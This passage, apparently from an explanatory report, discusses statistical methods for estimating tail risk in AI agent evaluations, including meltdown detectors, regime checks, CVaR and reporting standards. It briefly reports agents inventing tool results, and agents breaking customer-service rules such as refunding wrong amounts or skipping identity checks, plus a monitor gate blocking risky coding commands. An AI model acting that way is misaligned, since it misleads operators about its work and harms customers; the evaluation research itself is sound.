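Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) also looked for lasting breakdowns in shorter work. In *Beyond pass@1*, they tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing that would take a person anywhere from five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, yielding 23,392 completed episodes. In the simpler scaffold, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest.

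They use *meltdown* for a change from coherent work to looping, self-contradiction or invented tool results. To detect one, they take an agent's last five tool calls and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of calls that went to tool i. A meltdown begins at the first step where H is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier. DeepSeek V3 had meltdowns in 19% of its attempts at the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while the other eight models had them in 4% or fewer.

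This detector measures how varied an agent's tool calls are, which isn't what its name suggests. Among five calls, H exceeds 1.711 only when the agent has used at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs a test could trigger the detector, while an agent that repeats one call forever has an entropy of 0. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also had the highest partial-credit scores on the longest tasks. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to strong models trying ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that strong models switch between tools more often.

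They also report that the variance of success was 2.4 to 2.6 times as high on longer tasks as on shorter ones for the best four models. Most of this increase follows from the success rate ρ, because the variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt is ρ(1 − ρ). GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 90.7% of attempts at shorter tasks and 72.7% at longer ones, which predicts a ratio of 2.35. The reported ratio is 2.37, so it provides almost no information beyond the two success rates.

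Some models' success rates fell faster with task length than a constant failure rate per step would predict, more likely because longer tasks have harder steps. Khanal and colleagues attribute the steeper fall to positive correlation between errors, but if the average error rate stays the same, such correlation makes error-free attempts more common, as clustering did for the invented agent. Either way, the study can't establish non-ergodic behaviour over a long run, because every attempt started in a fresh copy of its workspace.

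*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) offers better evidence of errors that persist within a task. Nine mostly older models worked through synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps, such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain of links. Once an agent made an error, it rarely recovered. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third.

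Mittal reads this fall as a rising *hazard*, the chance of a first error at the next step for an agent that has made none so far. But if errors persist, accuracy would also fall at a constant hazard, because the share of agents that have made an error keeps growing. To measure the hazard, an evaluator has to count only the agents that are still error-free at each step. The results on the chain of links suggest a rising hazard for some models. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links, so a constant hazard predicts 76% with 16, but the measured success rate was 13%.

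### Checking for non-ergodic runs

There is no accepted measure of how far a process is from being ergodic, and Baumann and colleagues list finding one as an open problem. A practical check is to compare the variance of run totals with n times the variance of one episode's score, where n is the number of episodes in a run. The ratio should be close to 1 if the episodes are independent.

| Episodes per run | Ratio with clustered failures | Ratio with regimes |
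|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 46.9 |

A high ratio at one run length could come from either regimes or short-range correlation. As runs get longer, the ratio levels off with short-range correlation but keeps growing with regimes. The check needs several runs, because a regime that never changes can't be detected from the variation within one run. It can also miss a rare regime. For the invented agent, the chance that a test includes no run from the bad regime is 35% with ten runs and 4% with 30.

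A histogram of run totals may have two peaks. The invented agent's totals centre on 79 in the good regime and −131 in the bad one, with few in between. But the rare disaster that loses 200 points also produces two peaks without any regime, so the evaluator should check whether the bad runs contain failures throughout, which suggests a regime, or one huge loss, which suggests a disaster.

A single peak in the totals doesn't rule out regimes either. If the failure rate were 1.5% in 90% of runs and 6.5% in the rest, the average would still be 2% and the totals would have only one peak, but the chance of a total below 0 would be 9.4%, almost twice the figure for independent failures.

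### Estimating the tail anyway

Repeating whole runs is the most reliable remedy, because counting bad runs stays valid whatever happens inside them. If 10,000 episodes are available, 100 runs of 100 episodes would include about ten runs in the bad regime. A single run of 10,000 episodes would have a 90% chance of being in the good regime, where it would give a precise but misleading failure rate of about 1%. Repetition works only if each run redraws whatever sets the regime, such as the simulated market, the customers or the state of the server. Three runs with the same seed don't fully redraw these conditions.

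An operator can use the same idea to lower the risk. If restarting the invented agent every 100 episodes redrew its regime, the chance of a total below 0 over 1,000 episodes would fall from 10% to about 1.5%. Khanal and colleagues recommend a similar restart, from the last verified checkpoint, when an agent shows signs of a meltdown. Restarting won't help if the cause of the poor performance is outside the agent or persists in its saved notes.

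Fitting a mixture makes more use of the same runs. For two regimes, the chance of K failures in a run of n episodes is

P(K = k) = w · B(k; n, p₁) + (1 − w) · B(k; n, p₂),

where B is the binomial probability, p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and w is the share of runs in the first regime. The evaluator chooses the three values that make the observed counts most probable, and can then calculate the tail probability for other run lengths. The main uncertainty is the share of bad runs. Even if ten of 100 runs clearly belong to the bad regime, the 95% interval for its share is 4.9% to 17.6%, and the tail probability for long runs has the same range. The number of regimes is an assumption, and the fit can't include one that the test never met.

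For runs that can end permanently, the evaluator can model the survival time. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate is the number of endings divided by the total time all runs were active. GPT-5.6 Sol's three companies were active for 882 days in total and two failed, which gives a hazard of 0.23% per day and a 32% chance of lasting 500 days. This method handles surviving runs correctly because it counts their active days without treating them as ended. To get the tail probability, the evaluator combines the survival time with the earnings up to that point, as in the robot example.

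The weak point is the assumption of a constant hazard, which would have predicted the wrong success rate for Qwen2.5-72B at 16 links. Two bankruptcies close to the same day also suggest a critical period, although two events are weak evidence. Pooling different agents causes an error in the other direction, because the weakest fail first and the hazard of the remaining group falls even if no individual agent becomes safer. An evaluator can estimate a separate hazard for each stage of a run, but then needs to observe failures in every stage.

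For compounding rewards, the remedy is to transform the running total so that its changes no longer depend on its size. The logarithm does this in the coin toss. When the right function is unknown, Baumann and colleagues estimate it from data in their 2023 paper. They measure how the variance v of the rewards changes with the running total u, and use

h(x) = ∫ 1/√v(u) du, from 0 to x.

The function is flatter where rewards vary more. If their standard deviation is proportional to the total, 1/√v is proportional to 1/u, and its integral, which must start above 0, is a logarithm. An evaluator can apply the function to the recorded totals and the threshold, then fit a normal distribution to the changes in the transformed totals.

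This works only when the size of the total drives the variation. The transformation can't remove a regime, because the failure rate still differs from run to run. A logarithm is also undefined for totals of zero or less, which the invented agent reaches in 5.1% of its runs. Baumann and colleagues add that the right function may vary with the agent's state and actions, and that researchers have so far tried these methods only in fairly simple environments.

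A policy trained on transformed rewards won't necessarily have the lowest tail probability either. In the coin toss, a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round has the best long-run growth but still has a 31% chance of losing money over 100 rounds, while a player who stakes nothing has no chance of losing money.

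## What a report should state

A reader can't judge a tail probability without knowing how the evaluator obtained it, and agent benchmarks often omit that information. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA, whose results lack formal confidence intervals, and attributes this to the cost of long agent runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports that many benchmarks run each agent only once and that comparisons between agents often involve no statistical test.

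A report of a tail probability should give:

1. The threshold, the consequence that justifies it, and whether it applies at the end of the run or at any point.
2. The number of episodes per run and the reason for it.
3. The number of independent runs, and what changed between them, such as tasks, random seeds and the agent's memory.
4. The raw count of runs below the threshold, with their totals if there are only a few.
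5. The interval, its confidence level, whether it is one-sided, and whether it covers only the tested tasks or also new ones, a distinction NIST draws for benchmark scores.
6. The distribution assumed, if the estimate is not a plain count.
7. The evidence that episodes are independent, if the estimate depends on it.
8. The lowest total and the largest single loss observed, so that a reader can see how far the estimate extrapolates.
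9. The mean bad total.

If a report has room for only one of these, it should give the raw count, because a reader can calculate the interval from it. A bare "5%" could mean 1 bad run in 20, with an interval from 0.1% to 25%, or 50 in 1,000, with an interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

### A complete statement and a poor one

Suppose an evaluator tests the invented agent for 100 runs, or 10,000 episodes, and the agent fails 200 of them. A poor report of this test might read:

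> The agent averages 58 points per run and has only a 2.4% chance of making a loss.

A complete one would be longer:

> A run is 100 consecutive episodes, about one week of work, and a total score below 0 means that the week made a loss. The evaluators fixed the threshold, the run length and the number of runs before testing. Every run began with a cleared memory, a new random seed and newly drawn tasks, as each week of real use will. The agent ended 5 of 100 test runs below 0, or 5% (two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval 1.6% to 11.3%), with totals of −5, −5, −5, −26 and −26 (mean −13). It failed 200 of the 10,000 episodes. From this failure rate, convolution gives a 5.1% chance of a total below 0 (range 3.1% to 8.1%), assuming that episodes are independent. Two checks support this assumption. The variance of the run totals was 1.1 times the value expected for independent episodes, and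 one failure directly followed another 5 times, against an expected 4. No episode lost more than 20 points, but a larger loss could still occur in up to 3% of runs (one-sided 95% limit). The estimate does not extend to longer runs, other kinds of task or totals below −26.

The 2.4% in the poor report comes from the normal approximation. The evaluator's own runs ended below 0 twice as often, but the report omits this. It also omits the length of a run, which matters because the same agent's chance of a total below 0 is 33% over 20 episodes. Finally, it doesn't give the number of runs, so the reader can't tell whether the evaluator tested five or five thousand.

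The two independence checks are informative because dependent episodes would give very different results. An agent with the two regimes from the previous section would have a variance ratio of about 5.5, and the agent with clustered failures would have about 100 pairs of neighbouring failures. The 3% limit for unseen larger losses is a concern because such losses could raise the tail probability from about 5% to 8%. No calculation on these 10,000 episodes can remove this uncertainty.

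### How bad the bad runs are

The main objection to the tail probability is that it counts a run that ends at −1 the same as a run that ends at −10,000. Multiplying all the invented agent's scores by 100 would leave its chance of a total below 0 at 5.1%, but would change its mean bad total from −14 to −1,355.

A third agent scores +1 in nearly every episode but loses 999 points in 0.042% of them. Like the other two agents in this table, it has a mean total of 58 over 100 episodes.

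| Agent | Total below 0 | Mean bad total | Average of the worst 5% of runs | Average shortfall per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 5.1% | −14 | −14 | 0.7 |
| Two regimes | 10.2% | −129 | −183 | 13 |
| Rare loss of 999 | 4.1% | −921 | −740 | 38 |

Ranking agents by tail probability would put the agent with the rare huge loss first. Compared with independent failures, the regimes double the tail probability but make the average bad run fall more than nine times as far below the threshold.

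The mean bad total can also mislead if reported alone. If the first agent got worse, so that another 5% of its runs ended at −5 instead of above 0, its mean bad total would improve from −14 to −9 because the new bad runs are milder. The last column avoids this by counting every good run as a shortfall of zero. With a threshold of 0, its value is the tail probability multiplied by the size of the mean bad total.

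### Samuelson's argument about repeated gambles

The economist Paul Samuelson made a similar objection in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He had offered a colleague a coin-toss bet that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused a single toss but said he would accept 100, because he would then be almost sure to come out ahead. He was right about the probability, since he would lose money only with 33 wins or fewer, which happens about once in 2,300 sequences. But the largest possible loss had grown from $100 to $10,000, and Samuelson argued that the probability of a gain isn't enough to decide whether to take the bet.

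His proof works backwards from the last toss. Assume that the colleague judges a gamble by its *expected utility*, the average of what each outcome would be worth to him, and that he would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth he might reach along the way. After 99 tosses, he would want to refuse the 100th whatever had happened, so 100 tosses are worse for him than 99. The same reasoning rules out the 99th toss, then the 98th, and eventually all of them.

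The invented agent's bad runs also become rarer and deeper as runs get longer.

| Episodes per run | Total below 0 | Mean bad total | Average shortfall per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | −5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.1% | −14 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 0.7% | −20 | 0.15 |

In this case, longer runs have larger shortfalls, but these are rare enough that the average shortfall is smaller, so an operator who cares only about that average should prefer longer runs. Samuelson's objection matters to an operator for whom one loss of 20 points is much worse than four losses of 5, for example because the larger loss would close the business.

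Samuelson warned in a footnote that his theorem fails if the person would accept the single bet at a higher income, provided large losses are not infinitely bad. Ross (1999) went further in *Adding Risks*, arguing that accepting a long sequence of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common. His conditions include a limit on how much a loss can reduce utility and no limit on how much a gain can increase it.

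In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) studied people who become more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer, as economists usually assume. He found that the wealth they need to accept a sequence of gambles usually rises with its length. One fairly cautious type would accept Samuelson's toss with wealth of $401 but need $1,103 to accept 11 tosses. The dispute is therefore about how bad large losses are for the person who bears them, which the probability of a loss doesn't measure.

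Samuelson's remedy was to divide the stakes. A hundred bets of $2 against $1 have the same 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss, but the most the colleague could lose is $100. An operator can similarly limit how much any one of an agent's episodes can spend or change. With a threshold of 0, this could remove most of the possible damage without changing the tail probability.

### Conditional value-at-risk

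Reports usually pair a tail probability with *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall. CVaR is the average total among the worst fraction α of runs, such as the worst 5%. Because that fraction is fixed, adding mildly bad runs can't improve CVaR the way it improved the mean bad total.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for rewards, where low values are bad, as

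CVaR_α = E[S_n | S_n ≤ λ],

where λ is the value-at-risk at level α. This definition needs care when totals move in steps. The invented agent's value-at-risk at 1% is −26, but 1.5% of its runs end there or lower, and their average is −33. The average of exactly the worst 1% is −37. An equivalent of the worst-α average that handles steps correctly is

CVaR_α = max over λ of [λ − E[max(λ − S_n, 0)]/α].

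Sources also differ in which tail they average. *SHARP* (2026), a method for comparing social harms from language models, gives higher scores to greater risk, so it averages the upper tail. Its main safety measure is CVaR at a level of 0.95, the average risk over the worst 5% of prompts. Because this CVaR is calculated across prompts, it differs from the CVaR of an agent's total score over repeated runs.

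CVaR is harder to estimate than a tail probability because it depends on the size of the rarest losses. In the previous sections, an event that loses 200 points once in 10,000 episodes moved the invented agent's mean bad total from −14 to −35. A test of 100 runs would contain no such event 37% of the time, and the evaluator would then report a figure near −14.

*Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010), on estimating insurance and banking losses by simulation, notes that for heavy-tailed losses the error in CVaR is typically much larger than the error in the value-at-risk. The simple error formula also understates the error in CVaR, because it ignores the error in the estimated value-at-risk. If losses have an infinite mean, CVaR doesn't exist.

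*Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) shows that the best error rate, the kind a normal distribution would suggest, is possible only when the tail is about as light as a normal one. Estimating the value-at-risk also requires it to change smoothly with α, but the invented agent's value-at-risk is −5 at α = 5% and 16 at α = 5.1%. Even a test of 1,000 runs would therefore give −5 a little more than half the time and 16 otherwise.

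Checking someone else's CVaR also takes many runs. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) simulated forecasters who underestimated both value-at-risk and CVaR by a constant factor, with heavy-tailed losses. In most cases, detecting even quite large underestimates took a large sample. The largest sample tested was 6,000, and the paper recommends more than that for the worst 1% of outcomes or less. Far smaller samples were enough when the tails were lighter. For the invented agent, 6,000 runs would be 600,000 episodes.

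An evaluator with 100 runs can report the totals of the bad runs and their mean. The evaluator can also report a CVaR at 5%, with a warning that it is the mean of only five runs. A CVaR at 1% would be the worst total, and one run is too little evidence to support a claim.

### What current frameworks ask for

The reliability framework of Rabanser and colleagues separates how often an agent does harm from how bad the harm is. They tested 15 models on GAIA and on τ-bench's customer service tasks, with five attempts at each task. A language model judges whether each attempt broke a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. It grades the most serious violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is

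1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation].

This is the same product as the average shortfall in the table above and has the same limitation. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score to avoid hiding rare catastrophic harm, but this formula can hide it too. The framework reports both components, which are more useful than their product.

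Princeton University's *Methodology* page gives a model with no violations a perfect severity score of 1. Its τ-bench test used 26 tasks with five attempts at each, or 130 attempts per model. For a model with no violations, the zero-count formula gives an upper limit on the violation rate of 2.3% if attempts are independent, and 11% if all five attempts at a task always agree. At a violation rate of 1% per task, 63% of runs of 100 independent tasks would contain at least one violation.

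Princeton University's *Key Findings* page reports that recent models break the rules much less often, but serious violations persist. It recommends that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before deploying an agent.

Some of the same researchers asked for changes to NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark evaluations. NIST announced the first draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft already mentions worst-case behaviour as a possible objective. It asks NIST to recommend that reports also give worst-case outcomes, the distribution of failure severity and the variation between runs, and to warn against treating a single run as proof of reliability.

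The request for the severity distribution seems right, but the requested worst-case outcomes are less useful unless the report also gives the number of runs. Neither request specifies a threshold or a run length, so an evaluator could satisfy both without giving a tail probability.

The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluation bodies, does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and the work of Rabanser and colleagues, among others.

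Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, come closest to a full decision procedure. They propose a way to approve changes to an agent already in use, starting from its logs. In their main test, a second model scores the risk of each command from a coding agent, and a gate blocks the risky ones. They replay the logged episodes under the new gate, keeping the recorded result if the gate would not have intervened and using a value the operator declared in advance if it would have ended the episode. If the gate lets the agent try again after a blocked command, the log doesn't record what would have happened next, so they either calculate bounds or rerun the episode from a saved state.

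Their rule, also declared in advance, approved a gate only if 95% limits put harm at no more than 25% of episodes and success at no less than 37%. From a log of 7,200 episodes, they could only narrow the harm rate to between 24.4% and 34.5% for one gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% for another, which was not enough to decide either case. After rerunning only the episodes that each gate interrupted, they estimated harm rates of 27.9% and 15.8%. Live tests gave 28.8% and 16.5%. With either set of results, the rule rejected the first gate and approved the second. If they had treated every refusal as the end of the episode, they would have estimated the first gate's harm rate at 24.5% and approved it.

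The logs also limited what Zhao and colleagues could certify. For a gate that ends episodes, the 95% limit on the rate of harm per episode was 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step and 15.9% when it recorded only whether harm occurred. An operator concerned with a total score would still need to combine these rates over a run. Zhao and colleagues allow CVaR as the risk measure, but their approval test used rates of harm and success.

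### Comparing two agents

Tail probabilities are comparable only when the run length, threshold, tasks and tools are the same. Changing the run length alone can reverse which agent has the higher tail probability, as it does for the agents with and without regimes between 20 and 100 episodes.

A report that compares two agents should test the difference between their tail probabilities. Suppose one agent scores below the threshold in 5 of 100 runs and another in 12 of 100. The second agent's rate is more than twice the first's, but two agents with equal tail probabilities would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison that failed for this reason. Its test correctly described the two runs it had, but two runs could not show that the methods differed.

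Comparing many agents makes a lucky result likely. If ten agents all had the invented agent's tail probability of 5.1% and each completed 100 runs, at least one would have two or fewer bad runs 69% of the time. The evaluator should therefore do fresh runs of the winning agent before reporting its rate. To determine which agents differ, the evaluator can use a stricter significance threshold instead. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares three pairs of agents using *Holm's method*, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 5%/3, the next below 5%/2 and the last below 5%.

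Counting which agent finished ahead in more paired runs is a poor substitute for comparing tail probabilities, because the results can be circular. In Samuelson's example, option X brings a small gain slightly more than half the time and otherwise a large loss. Y always brings nothing. Z brings a small loss slightly more than half the time and otherwise a large gain. X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, but Z beats X about three times in four. Ranking by tail probability at one fixed threshold can't produce such a circle.

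If one agent has the smaller tail probability and the other has the better mean bad total, these two statistics don't determine which agent is preferable. The report should give both figures for both agents and leave the decision to whoever would bear the losses.

### Thresholds chosen after the test

In the model statement, moving the threshold from 0 to −5 would reduce the number of bad runs from 5 to 2. The interval would then be 0.2% to 7.0%, with no adjustment for the evaluator having looked at both thresholds. Zhao and colleagues warn that an operator could choose a definition of loss or a margin that favours approval, and they fixed these choices before most of their experiments.

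Sometimes a sensible threshold becomes clear only after the test, for example when an operator learns how much a loss costs. The simplest remedy is to fix the new threshold, then count bad runs in a new set of runs. If new runs are too expensive, the report can state that the threshold was chosen after the test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* labels each of its analyses as planned, exploratory or added after the runs.

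Another option is a limit that holds for all thresholds at once. By the *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality*, the observed share of M runs below any threshold is within

√(ln(40)/(2M))

of the true probability, at every threshold simultaneously, with 95% confidence. For 100 runs this is 13.6 percentage points, so 5 bad runs would give an upper limit of 18.6% instead of 11.3%. With 1,000 runs, the margin is 4.3 points.

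An evaluator can also choose a rank in advance, such as the lowest total, instead of a specific threshold. After 59 independent runs, the evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of future runs will end below the lowest total observed. This guarantee fails if the evaluator compares the statements based on the lowest, second-lowest and third-lowest totals and reports the most favourable one.
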